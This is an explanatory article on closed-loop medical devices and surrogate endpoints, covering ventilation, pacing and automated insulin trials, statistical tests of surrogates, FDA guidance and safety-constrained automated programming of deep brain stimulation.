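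The trial can rule out a large benefit on the primary endpoint, but not a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 540 events, enough to detect a reduction of about 22%, but recorded 346. That gave them roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

The AHI also exaggerated how much treatment patients received. The figures of 2.8 to 3.7 came from the machines, which record only while a patient is wearing the mask. Average use was 3.8 hours a day by the end, counting people who had given up, while patients slept for 5.2 hours at the start of the trial. Suppose all that use was during sleep and the AHI went back to 43 when the mask was off. The average over the whole night would be:

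(3.8 × 3 + 1.4 × 43) / 5.2 ≈ 14

That is still a big improvement on 43, but barely below the trial's entry threshold of 15. ASV might do more for people who wear it all night, though the researchers found no significant effect among those who used it for at least half their usual sleeping time.

The ADVENT-HF team recruited 198 patients with central apnoea instead of the planned 430 because of events outside the trial. ResMed issued a safety notice about the SERVE-HF results in May 2015, and the team paused enrolment while an independent committee reviewed the data. The committee found no safety problem, but France and Germany still barred the trial from enrolling more of these patients.

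The trial ended early, in June 2021, when Philips recalled its machines because the sound-damping material around the motor could break down. A machine with that fault could still keep a patient's breathing steady, so the fault would not show up in the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI).

European guidelines continued to advise against pressure masks for central apnoea in people with weakly pumping hearts. As with CAST, the evidence of harm applies to the patients studied, and SERVE-HF did not include people with obstructive apnoea or those whose hearts pump out a normal share of their blood.

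### Pacemakers that raise the heart rate during exercise

Heart rate is another signal that a device can control easily. About half of people with heart failure have stiff hearts, which pump out a normal share of the blood inside them but do not fill easily. In many of these people, heart rate also rises too little during exercise, and they tire quickly. The amount of blood pumped each minute is the heart rate multiplied by the volume of each beat (the stroke volume), so a faster rate ought to help.

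A rate-adaptive pacemaker detects when a person is active, usually with a motion sensor, and speeds up the heart. It does not measure whether the heart is pumping more blood, so if the faster rate fails to help, it has no reading that would lead it to slow the heart back down.

*Anti-bradycardia pacing*, a systematic review, describes the RAPID-HF trial, which tested rate-adaptive pacing in people with stiff hearts. Surgeons implanted pacemakers in 29 people, who then had four weeks with rate-adaptive pacing on and four weeks with it off, in random order, with a four-week break in between. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew which setting was active.

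| Average result during exercise | Pacing off | Pacing on | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 109 | 123 | < 0.001 |
| Oxygen use at the anaerobic threshold (ml/kg/min) | 10.4 | 10.7 | 0.46 |
| Peak oxygen use (ml/kg/min) | 16.5 | 16.8 | 0.27 |

The primary endpoint was the anaerobic threshold, the level of effort above which muscles need more energy than their oxygen supply can provide. A treatment that helped people exercise should have raised it.

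The pacemakers raised the heart rate by 13%, but each beat pumped less blood, which offset the gain. An 11% fall in stroke volume would cancel it. *Rate-adaptive pacing in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* explains why this is likely in a stiff heart. A faster rate leaves less time between beats, and a stiff ventricle needs that time to relax and fill. A healthy heart keeps up its output during exercise by contracting and relaxing more quickly, but the output of a stiff heart rises only a little with the rate and soon levels off.

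Heart rate had looked like a good target because, in observational data, patients whose rate rises less during exercise also tend to have less exercise capacity. Some of them may have a slow rate because their hearts cannot fill any faster, and raising the rate would not correct that.

The trial had only 29 patients, but each tried both settings, which provides more information than splitting them into two groups would. The 95% confidence interval for the change in peak oxygen use, calculated from the reported p-values, is about −0.3 to 1.1 ml/kg/min. That excludes a gain of more than about 7%, so a large benefit is unlikely in patients like these. A small benefit is still possible, and the trial provides no reliable evidence about survival.

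*Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*, a review for anaesthetists, also reports more adverse events with the treatment in RAPID-HF. Enrolment took from 2014 to 2022, partly because participation was demanding and many cardiologists already had firm views about pacing.

#### Two trials in which pacing helped

A different use of pacing gave better results in the myPACE trial. Its 106 participants had the same kind of heart failure and already had pacemakers, normally set to keep the heart from falling below 60 beats a minute. Doctors gave some of them a personalised minimum rate instead, and these patients had better quality of life, were more active and had less atrial fibrillation. Their pacemakers did not respond to a sensor, so myPACE does not test closed-loop control, but it shows that the failure in RAPID-HF does not generalise to every increase in heart rate.

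*Adaptive blood pressure–modulated atrial pacing in hypertensive HFpEF patients*, a small trial of a true feedback loop, also reported benefits. It tested pacemakers that changed the heart rate in response to blood pressure readings taken at home.

 

Sixteen people with high blood pressure spent three weeks on this system and three weeks on ordinary pacing, in random order and without knowing which was active. Their scores on the heart-failure questionnaire improved by 15% with the adaptive system and worsened by 3% with ordinary pacing. The distance they could walk in six minutes increased from the start by 36 metres with the adaptive system and 8 metres with ordinary pacing.

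Treadmill time rose by 83 seconds with the adaptive system and by 71 seconds with ordinary pacing. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two differ by just 12 seconds, so the exercise result is weaker evidence for the adaptive system than it first appears. Symptoms moved into a milder category in 55.6% of patients with the adaptive system and 11% with ordinary pacing. Those percentages match 5 and 1 out of 9 people, so they probably don't cover all 16 patients. The questionnaire scores are more convincing because patients did not know which system they were using, but three weeks is too short to find out whether the adaptive system prevents hospital stays or deaths.

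## Does automated insulin delivery improve outcomes as well as glucose readings?

Automated insulin delivery keeps glucose in a safe range for more of the day, which probably means fewer complications later for people with type 1 diabetes. The evidence for this comes mostly from a long trial of older insulin treatment. Trials of automated pumps have been too short to measure damage to the eyes or kidneys and too small to reliably compare rates of rare emergencies. In two large trials of other patients, aiming for lower glucose led to more deaths.

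### How the loop works

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, so patients depend on insulin from injections or a pump. If they get too little, their glucose rises and the body burns fat instead of glucose, releasing acids called ketones, which can build up to dangerous levels (diabetic ketoacidosis). Too much insulin makes glucose fall, and a severe low can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness.

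The algorithm in an automated pump compares each sensor reading with the set point and predicts where glucose is heading. On one common pump, the sensor sends a reading every minute and the algorithm adjusts the insulin every five minutes, according to Tandem Diabetes' *FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus Sensor Readings on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump*. Algorithms predict glucose half an hour to a few hours ahead because insulin takes more than an hour to have its full effect. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning users still tell the pump when they eat.

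Researchers usually judge these systems by two measures. Time in range is the percentage of the day that the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL. HbA1c is a laboratory test of how much of the haemoglobin in a patient's red blood cells has glucose attached. It reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, and doctors convert it with a simple formula:

average glucose (mg/dL) = 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7

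An HbA1c of 7% therefore corresponds to an average of about 154 mg/dL, and 9% to about 212.

Time in range is calculated from the same sensor readings that control the pump, so it cannot reveal a steady error in the sensor. HbA1c can reveal such an error because it is measured from a blood sample. But HbA1c reflects only average glucose, so a patient who swings between 50 and 250 mg/dL can have the same HbA1c as one who stays near 150 mg/dL.

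### Six months on a closed-loop pump

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 168 people, two to one, to a closed-loop system or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day.

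Patients using the system spent about 13 fewer minutes each day below 70 mg/dL than the comparison group, so the system did not achieve the improvement by causing more lows. Their HbA1c, a separate measurement, was also 0.33 percentage points lower (0.13 to 0.53), which confirms that their average glucose had fallen.

Other trials have found similar gains. *A Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (2020) found the same 11-point difference in children aged 6 to 13 over 16 weeks. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, reports average gains in time in range of 7 to 15 points, with lows either falling or not rising significantly. It also reports less fear of lows and better quality of life, which patients notice without checking their glucose.

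Emergencies are harder to study. Nobody in the trial by Brown and colleagues had a severe low, usually defined as one that requires another person's help, and one person in the closed-loop group had ketoacidosis. Because only 112 people used the system, for half a year, the true rate of severe lows could still be about 5 per 100 patients a year.

### Severe lows and ketoacidosis

Pooling trials provides more events, but still very few. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that severe lows were 1.7 times as common with automated delivery, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 4.60. This interval is compatible with anything from a moderate reduction to a large increase.

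The meta-analysis's ketoacidosis result looks more worrying. Seven of the eight cases were in children using automated delivery, and the reported rate ratio is 2.24 (1.13 to 4.42). That interval is implausibly narrow for eight cases. A standard calculation for seven events against one puts each limit about a factor of eight from the estimate, but the published limits are only a factor of two away.

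Trials also often assign more patients to the automated group. If two-thirds of the children had used automated delivery and it had no effect on ketoacidosis, chance alone would put at least seven of eight cases in that group about 20% of the time. The result is a reason to keep counting cases, but it does not establish that automated delivery causes more of them.

Two 2026 reviews are consistent with this reading. *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children*, which covers children under 7, reports an odds ratio of 2.16 for ketoacidosis, with an interval from 0.22 to 21. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* finds no consistent increase in either emergency. It attributes the ketoacidosis cases to people not using the device as instructed or to failures of the infusion set (the tube and small cannula that carry insulin into the body).

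Pump users normally take no long-acting insulin, so if the infusion set's tube blocks or comes loose, their bodies can run out of insulin within hours. The algorithm may respond correctly to the rising glucose by increasing the dose, but none of that insulin reaches the patient.

Records from ordinary use show similar causes. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* analysed more than 8,600 users of the CamAPS FX algorithm over more than 500,000 days of closed-loop use. It reported 13 cases of ketoacidosis and 11 severe lows, or roughly one of each per 100 years of use. The closed loop was not running during six of the ketoacidosis cases, and four involved infusion set failures. Seven of the severe lows appeared to follow excessive doses that users gave themselves. These rates are low, but the study had no comparison group, and users may not have reported every event.

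### Does lower glucose prevent complications?

The main evidence comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), published in 1993. It randomly assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to ordinary insulin treatment or to intensive treatment, which meant at least three injections a day or a pump, plus frequent finger-prick tests. HbA1c settled at about 9% with ordinary treatment and 7% with intensive treatment.

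Over an average of 6.5 years, intensive treatment cut the risk of developing eye disease by 76% in people who had none at the start, and the risk of progression by 54% in people who already had mild eye disease. It also reduced kidney and nerve damage. Researchers kept following the patients after the trial. About 27 years after it began, 43 people from the intensive group had died, compared with 64 from the other group.

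The DCCT randomly assigned treatment, so its results showed that lowering patients' glucose benefited them. However, severe lows were about three times as common with the treatment. Automated pumps have lowered HbA1c without a clear increase in lows, so they may provide some of the same benefit with less risk.

The DCCT also shows how a short trial could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that intensive treatment is bad for the eyes. In the first year, eye disease worsened in about 13% of the intensive-treatment group and 8% of the ordinary-treatment group. The benefit to the eyes appeared only after several years.

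The DCCT data can provide a rough estimate of what an automated pump might achieve. In the DCCT, each 10% relative reduction in HbA1c was associated with roughly a 40% lower risk of worsening eye disease. In the trial by Brown and colleagues, HbA1c was about 7.4% at the start, so a difference of 0.33 points is a relative reduction of about 4.5%. If the same relationship holds, the risk of worsening eye disease would fall by about a fifth. This assumes that the lower HbA1c lasts for years and that the benefit is similar whether a person or a program chooses the dose. Both assumptions are plausible, but no trial of automated delivery has tested them.

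| Outcome in type 1 diabetes | Evidence for automated delivery |
| --- | --- |
| Time in range and HbA1c | Randomised trials show improvement |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | Randomised trials show a reduction or no significant increase |
| Severe lows and ketoacidosis | Trials have recorded too few events to tell |
| Eye, kidney and nerve damage | Inferred from the DCCT |
| Survival | Inferred from follow-up of DCCT patients |

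Pregnancy could provide an earlier test, because outcomes for mother and baby are known within months. Doctors aim for tighter glucose control during pregnancy, and *Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy Versus Standard Therapy for Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (Miranda-Martinez, Beestrum and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of 63 to 140 mg/dL. In AiDAPT, a 2023 British trial, automated delivery raised time in that range by about 10 percentage points. But the trial had only 124 women, too few to show whether their babies were healthier.

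Some estimates of longer life are for a different disease, type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and often makes too little of it. RNZ's *Thousands of New Zealanders could live longer with continuous glucose monitoring* (2026) reports an estimated gain of about three months of life for people with type 2 diabetes who need intensive insulin treatment and use a glucose sensor instead of finger-prick tests. The estimate is for sensors, not automated pumps, and no trial has shown this gain. It also depends on better glucose control leading to longer life, which is less certain in type 2 diabetes.

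### Two trials in which tighter control increased deaths

The ACCORD trial (2008) enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had heart disease or a high risk of it. The intensive-treatment group aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, and the standard-treatment group aimed for 7.0 to 7.9%. The intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group 7.5%, so intensive treatment improved the reading. But 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% CI 1.01 to 1.46), and the researchers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years.

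Over four years, eye disease progressed in 7.3% of the intensively treated patients, compared with 10.4% of the other patients. HbA1c was therefore a good proxy for eye disease but a bad one for another outcome in the same trial, so a device company that measured only HbA1c and eye disease would have judged the treatment a success.

Low glucose may not have caused the deaths. In a later analysis, the extra deaths occurred mainly among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7%. Intensifying treatment with several drugs may have harmed people whose glucose did not respond, or those people may have been sicker in ways the researchers did not measure. The cause is still unknown. This matters for automated delivery because regulators have begun to clear these pumps for type 2 diabetes, where the DCCT is a less reliable guide.

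NICE-SUGAR (2009) tested tight glucose control in 6,104 adults in intensive care, most of whom did not have diabetes. Severe illness raises glucose, and an earlier trial at one Belgian hospital had found fewer deaths when doctors lowered it. In NICE-SUGAR, staff followed a computer algorithm to adjust an insulin drip, aiming for 81 to 108 mg/dL in one group and no more than 180 in the other. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients in the tight-control group and 24.9% of the others had died, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control.

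Severe low blood glucose, at or below 40 mg/dL, occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group, which suggests one cause of the harm. A later trial, TGC-Fast (2023), supports this explanation. Its 9,230 intensive-care patients did not receive early feeding through a vein. A better algorithm kept severe lows to 1.0% of the tight-control group, compared with 0.7% of the other group, and death rates were almost equal, at 10.5% and 10.1%. Avoiding severe lows may have removed the harm, though the change in feeding may also have mattered. Tight control did not reduce deaths either, so high glucose in these patients may be more a sign of severe illness than a cause of death.

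### When the sensor is wrong

Even in type 1 diabetes, glucose can guide treatment only if the sensor measures it correctly. The sensor sits in the fluid around cells, and glucose takes time to move there from the blood. The delay can reach 15 minutes, according to an endocrinologist in WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). With that delay, if blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a patient whose sensor shows 90 mg/dL is at 60. Prediction can correct for some of this error, but less well when glucose suddenly changes direction.

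Lying on the sensor during sleep can cause the opposite error, a falsely low glucose reading, because the pressure reduces the flow of fluid around the sensor. An automated pump may then cut insulin until the person rolls over. One short interruption usually does little harm, but the false reading can set off an alarm at night.

Drugs can also interfere with the sensor. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) can make some sensors read too high. *Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* describes a marked misreading in a 7-year-old boy on automated delivery in hospital after surgery. Manufacturing faults can also cause false highs, which are the more dangerous error in a closed loop. The FDA describes an earlier recall for such a fault in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*.

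#### The 2025 Abbott sensor fault

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were reading too low. According to Abbott (2025), the fault came from one production line and affected about 3 million sensors in the United States. The company estimated that about half of these had already been used or had expired. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. None of the deaths was in the United States, and the reports do not establish that the sensors caused the deaths.

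Some affected sensors probably drove automated pumps, though the FDA notice does not give a number. The dangers it describes come from people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. The clearest evidence about pumps comes from New Zealand, where Pharmac's *Continuous glucose monitors and insulin pumps* lists the Libre 3 Plus among the sensors the government funds for pump users. Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* warns that a false low can make the CamAPS system reduce insulin, which leads to very high glucose and ketones.

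The same notice reports intensive-care admissions for ketoacidosis but does not specify how many of those patients used automated pumps. In the United States, Abbott lists the Libre 3 Plus as compatible with automated systems such as the iLet and twiist, so the same failure was possible there.

If a sensor consistently reads too low, a closed loop cannot distinguish the error from truly low glucose, and a high-glucose alarm that depends on that sensor may never sound. The system would also count some hours of dangerously high glucose as time in range.

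New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, told clinicians in its first notice, *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025), that they did not need to contact patients because Abbott's app would do so. Health services later found that some users had not received or understood the warnings, and began contacting about 1,800 people.

Tandem recalled its Mobi insulin pumps because of a different fault. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026) reports that false blockage alarms stopped the insulin until the user responded. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. With this fault, a working sensor would show glucose rising, so the patient had a better chance of noticing the problem.

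### Why glucose holds up better than many proxies

The most important difference between glucose and the apnoea-hypopnoea index in SERVE-HF is the evidence that came before the device. The DCCT had shown that lowering glucose with insulin improved later health, whereas the most encouraging survival data for suppressing apnoea before SERVE-HF came from patients who happened to respond well to an earlier machine. Automated delivery also uses the same drug as the DCCT, so there is less reason to expect a new, harmful side effect.

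Glucose is also dangerous when it is either too high or too low. A search algorithm always ranks a lower tremor score as better, but a glucose controller that pushes too low produces a reading that everyone recognises as bad. Designers therefore have to choose a set point that balances the two risks. Among the CamAPS FX users, higher set points went with higher average glucose and less time in range, but also less time spent low. The choice still requires judgement. A person who lives alone, for example, might reasonably accept higher glucose to avoid a severe low at night.

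Independent measurements, such as a finger-prick or HbA1c, can catch errors that the loop misses. A pump can also switch to a fallback mode that delivers insulin at a steady rate when sensor data are missing or look doubtful, according to a comparison of systems by ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators. But the data may not look doubtful if the sensor is consistently wrong by a plausible amount.

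Measuring ketones is a further check because they can rise when glucose does not. About 10% of patients with ketoacidosis may not have markedly high glucose, according to *Simulation-Based Development, Stress Testing, and External Physiological Benchmarking*. In August 2026, the FDA authorised the first wearable device that continuously measures both glucose and ketones (FDA, 2026). It could warn patients of rising ketones even when their glucose looks normal. But both readings come from the same device, so a finger-prick is a more independent test when the readings do not match how the patient feels.

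## How can a sensor measure be shown fit to steer treatment?

Before automated insulin pumps came into everyday use, a randomised trial had shown that lowering glucose prevented complications, which gave doctors reason to trust it as a target. Most closed-loop devices follow signals that lack this evidence. Statisticians have several tests of whether a measurement can stand in for an outcome, and regulators have their own requirements for sensors. A measure can pass most of these and still be a poor target for a device that optimises it, so the finished device should also be tested in a trial that judges the device by a different measure.

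### A good sign and a worse result

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 2,000 people with Parkinson's disease to a standard or a new stimulator program. After a month, a wearable sensor classifies each person's movement as good or poor. The researchers then count how many people get through the next year without a fall.

| Sensor reading | Standard program: people without a fall | New program: people without a fall |
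| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 320 of 400 (80%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |
| Poor | 300 of 600 (50%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| All patients | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |

Under either program, people with a good reading are less likely to fall. The new program gives 300 more people a good reading, yet 110 more people fall under it. This is a case of the surrogate paradox.

If the sensor captured everything that mattered, the 300 extra good readings would have spared 90 people a fall, since people with a good reading are 30 percentage points less likely to fall. But at any given reading, the new program makes people 20 points more likely to fall, perhaps because it disturbs their balance. That adds 200 falls, for a net increase of 110. Someone who knew only the standard program's results and the new program's sensor readings would have predicted that 71% of people would avoid a fall.

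### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a surrogate should give the same answer as the true outcome about whether a treatment has any effect. Researchers usually check this with four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the proxy.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The proxy predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same proxy value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

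If Z is the treatment, S the proxy and T the true outcome, the last criterion is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know a patient's reading, knowing the treatment should not help us predict how the patient will do. The new stimulator program violates this condition, because people with the same reading do 20 points worse on it. We can detect the problem with these criteria only because the researchers recorded falls.

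Showing that a proxy meets the last criterion is hard because it requires showing that a difference does not exist. In a trial of 60 people, a 20-point gap would usually not be statistically significant, so the sensor would appear to pass. People with the same reading may also differ in other ways. Those who reach a good reading only with the new program may have been frailer to begin with, so comparing them with people who reached it on the standard program is no longer a randomised comparison.

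A proxy can meet the last criterion and still mislead. Suppose a patient's risk of an emergency depends only on glucose and is 5% in the target range, 10% above it and 40% below it. Under ordinary treatment, half the patients are in range and half are high, so the average risk is 7.5%. A new controller puts 80% in range, 5% high and 15% low. More patients are in range and average glucose is lower, but the average risk rises to 10.5%. Glucose still accounts for the whole effect. The mistake was to summarise it by the average or the share in range, neither of which shows that more patients are low.

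### The proportion of the effect explained

Few proxies capture everything a treatment does, so Laurence Freedman, Barry Graubard and Arthur Schatzkin proposed in 1992 to measure how much a proxy captures:

PE = 1 − (βₐ / β)

Here β is the treatment's total effect on the outcome, and βₐ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the proxy. If a treatment helps 10 more people in every 100 avoid a fall, but only 4 more in every 100 when we compare people with the same reading, the proportion explained is 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

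Despite its name, this number is not a true proportion, because it can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. For the new stimulator program, β is −11 points and βₐ is −20, which gives −82%. If a treatment gains 9 points through the sensor reading and loses 3 through side effects, its total effect is 6, and the formula gives 1 − (−3/6), or 150%.

Even an estimate of 100% can be falsely reassuring. If a treatment has a 5-point benefit and a 5-point harm, and the sensor detects neither, the two cancel and βₐ is zero. In frailer patients the harm might be 10 points, and the sensor would then miss a net harm of 5 points. The formula also divides by β, so the estimate is very imprecise unless the treatment has a large, well-measured effect.

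### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial shows how a proxy behaves under one treatment. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed in 2000 to combine many trials and calculate two quantities. The individual-level R² measures how closely proxy and outcome go together among patients, after allowing for which treatment each patient had. The trial-level R² measures how well a treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome. For trial i, the model is:

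βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + eᵢ

R²(trial) = 1 − (variance of e / variance of β)

αᵢ is the effect on the proxy, βᵢ is the effect on the outcome, γ₀ and γ₁ describe the line that best fits the trials, and eᵢ is how far a trial falls from the line. Real analyses also correct for the uncertainty in each trial's results. These five invented trials show what the calculation can do:

| Trial | Improvement in tremor score | Change in people without a fall (percentage points) |
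| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulation, lowest current | 2 | +4 |
| Stimulation, low current | 4 | +7 |
| Stimulation, medium current | 6 | +13 |
| Stimulation, high current | 8 | +16 |
| Sedative | 8 | −5 |

For the four stimulation trials, the trial-level R² is 0.98. The line fitted to them predicts that a treatment that improves the tremor score by 8 points will help about 16 more people in 100 avoid a fall. The sedative improves the score by 8 points but causes more people to fall. Including the sedative trial lowers R² to 0.005. A high trial-level R² is the best statistical support a proxy can have, but it applies only to treatments that work similarly to those already tested.

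The individual-level R² can't replace it. For example, extra heartbeats predicted death in individual patients, but the drugs that suppressed them increased deaths in CAST.

Closed-loop devices rarely have enough trials for this method. Adaptive servo-ventilation has only two large trials that recorded deaths. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so an R² of 1 would be uninformative. Most trials of sensor-programmed stimulators have compared settings within a single day, so they have no long-term outcomes to analyse.

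A parameter search also requires the sensor to rank settings correctly within one patient, including settings that clinicians seldom use. None of these statistics measures that. Researchers can test it by giving a patient several settings in random order and checking whether the sensor's ranking matches those of the patient and a blinded examiner. The San Francisco walking study did this, though in only three people.

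### What regulators ask of a sensor

Regulators and device makers commonly divide the evidence for a digital measure into the three stages that Jennifer Goldsack, Andrea Coravos and colleagues set out in 2020.

| Stage | Question | Example for a tremor watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Does the sensor record motion accurately? | Shake the watch at a known frequency on a test bench |
| Analytical validation | Does the software turn the recording into the right score? | Compare its scores with a neurologist's ratings of the same movements |
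| Clinical validation | Does the score reflect something that matters in the intended patients? | Compare its scores with patients' difficulty in eating or writing |

None of these stages requires anyone to optimise the score, so a watch could pass all three in patients on ordinary treatment and still give misleading scores when a search tries unusual settings.

The best-known regulatory success for a wearable measure is in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that weakens boys' muscles until they can no longer walk. Trials have usually measured how far a boy can walk in six minutes, which depends on his mood and effort that day. An ankle sensor can instead record the speed of every stride at home for weeks. Only 5% of his strides are faster than the 95th centile of stride velocity, so it estimates his best walking in daily life. The European Medicines Agency accepted this measure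 as a secondary endpoint in 2019 and as a primary endpoint in 2023.

That decision allows drug companies to use stride velocity to judge a treatment in boys who can still walk. Using it to steer a device would need further evidence. A powered leg brace tuned to this number could raise it by speeding up about 5% of the day's strides, even if the rest stayed the same or became less steady. A drug is less likely to cause such a change, because nobody adjusts a drug from stride to stride.

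#### The FDA's guidance on closed loops

In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA distinguishes the variable a device is meant to control from the one its sensor measures. For example, a device that gives oxygen to newborns is meant to control the oxygen in their arterial blood, but it usually has to rely on a pulse oximeter on the skin. The FDA recommends that manufacturers measure how closely the two agree in the intended patients and quantify where the relationship no longer holds. It also warns that a sensor accurate enough to display a reading may not be accurate enough to control a dose.

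Evidence from a clinical study may also not apply to a device that acts at a different rate. If the study tested a rule for adjusting a drip once an hour, a controller that applies the same rule more often is giving a different treatment. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider whether the faster rate affects safety. Manufacturers should also plan for users who trust the automation too much and stop checking the patient.

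The guidance is not binding and has relevant gaps. Parts of it can apply to implanted devices such as brain stimulators and pacemakers, but the FDA notes that these raise further issues outside its scope, including long-term use. It also gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises companies to discuss such designs with the agency. Most importantly, comparing a skin reading with arterial oxygen links two physiological measurements but does not show whether controlling them helps the patient. The agency considers that question when it weighs a device's benefits and risks.

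Since February 2026, the FDA has also applied a revised regulation on how manufacturers manage quality, which incorporates an international standard. The agency considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so the change does not raise the standard of evidence for a proxy.

Few AI systems for brain stimulation have got far through such a process. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* found that only 5.9% of 239 studies had tested a system on patients from another institution, and none of the systems was in routine use. Of 73 studies of adaptive stimulation, six had checked whether performance lasted. When researchers do check, they often find that it has declined. One program that recognised sleep from brain signals was 92% accurate at first and 76% on other nights, so a measure validated in one week may need validating again later.

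### Choosing a separate judge

If the same score is used to select a treatment and to judge it, the score is likely to overstate the treatment's benefit. Retesting removes the effect of luck, but the result still leaves out any symptom the sensor doesn't measure. A useful second measure therefore needs different weaknesses from the first. A patient's report or a blinded examination adds much more than a second wrist sensor that also measures tremor.

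A planned trial in Barcelona (NCT07369310) shows how this can work. Its primary outcome is a wearable reading, but the wearable doesn't choose the settings, according to the registration details republished by Syfrah (2026). Clinicians will choose them by the usual contact-by-contact survey in one group, and by combining clinical testing with scans of the lead's position and recordings of beta power in the other. Patients will wear motion sensors at home for a week before surgery and again three months after programming starts. The trial will compare how much the share of the day spent "off", when symptoms have returned, changes in each group.

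The researchers thus judge the settings with a sensor separate from the signals that guide them, but the separation is incomplete because beta power and the wearable's readings both mainly reflect slow movement. A setting that worsened speech or mood could still score well on both. The researchers will capture some of these effects with secondary outcomes, including quality of life and non-motor symptoms.

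The trial will also have only 20 participants, so it would probably miss any difference between the groups smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations. Only the outcome assessors will be blinded, so patients may behave differently because they know how their settings were chosen. After three months, everyone will switch to adaptive stimulation. With no group left on constant stimulation, it will be hard to separate the effect of the device from the effect of time.

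### Remedies in the design of devices and trials

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge by an endpoint withheld from the search | Luck and a narrow score | Harms that neither measure covers |
| Give the search several inputs | Symptoms and side effects that one sensor ignores | Badly chosen weights |
| Limit the settings it can try | Severe side effects and extreme settings | Harms that appear late or that nobody reports |
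| Retest the winning setting | Lucky measurement errors | Steady errors and omitted symptoms |
| Stop the search early | Harms that grow as the score is pushed higher | Ordinary noise |
| Record which setting patients keep using | Effects that no test measured | Habit and expectation |

#### Safe limits and several inputs

One small study combined most of these remedies. Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, tested a Bayesian search in nine people with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured tremor, and the program changed the stimulator itself. The program gave each setting a score, with lower scores better:

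score = tremor with the setting − tremor without stimulation + side-effect penalty

The watch rated tremor from 0 to 4. Patients rated their side effects, which added a penalty of 0 for none, 1 for mild, 4 for moderate and 5 for severe. A setting that reduced tremor from 3 to 1 but caused mild tingling would score −1, the same as one that reduced tremor from 3 to 2 with no side effects.

For the first ten patients, a neurologist set the highest voltage the program could try on each contact. In a second phase with seven patients, two of them from the first phase, the program found those limits itself. It began at 1 volt on each of the four contacts and built a separate model of how side effects grew with voltage. It considered only settings where even a pessimistic prediction of side effects stayed below "severe". With one contact active at a time, it could raise the limit by at most 1 volt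 if the patient had felt nothing, or half a volt after a mild side effect. After a moderate one, it could go no higher on that contact.

| Average tremor score in a full examination (lower is better) | No stimulation | Patient's usual setting | Program's setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurologist set the limits (10 patients) | 16.4 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Program found the limits (7 patients) | 23.7 | 6.1 | 4.7 |

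The program clearly found settings that worked. The evidence that they were as good as the usual ones is weaker, because the examiner and the patients knew which setting was on during the comparison, and nearly all the patients had the program's setting examined first.

The safe search was slower than its average of 17.7 tests makes it appear, because that average counts only settings with a single active contact. Six of the seven patients then had a second round that tested combinations of contacts, which brought the average to about 30 tests.

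*Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* misreports this study. It says that safe Bayesian optimisation cut adverse events from 12% to 5% in dystonia (a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions) despite learning only from data on benefit. Sarikhani and colleagues treated nobody with dystonia, reported no such percentages, and gave their program patients' reports of side effects. Their method would also be hard to transfer to dystonia, because the tremor search waited ten seconds, while the benefit of a new setting in dystonia can take weeks or months to appear. Lange, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Machine versus physician-based programming of deep brain stimulation in isolated dystonia*, list this delay among the reasons why programming is difficult.

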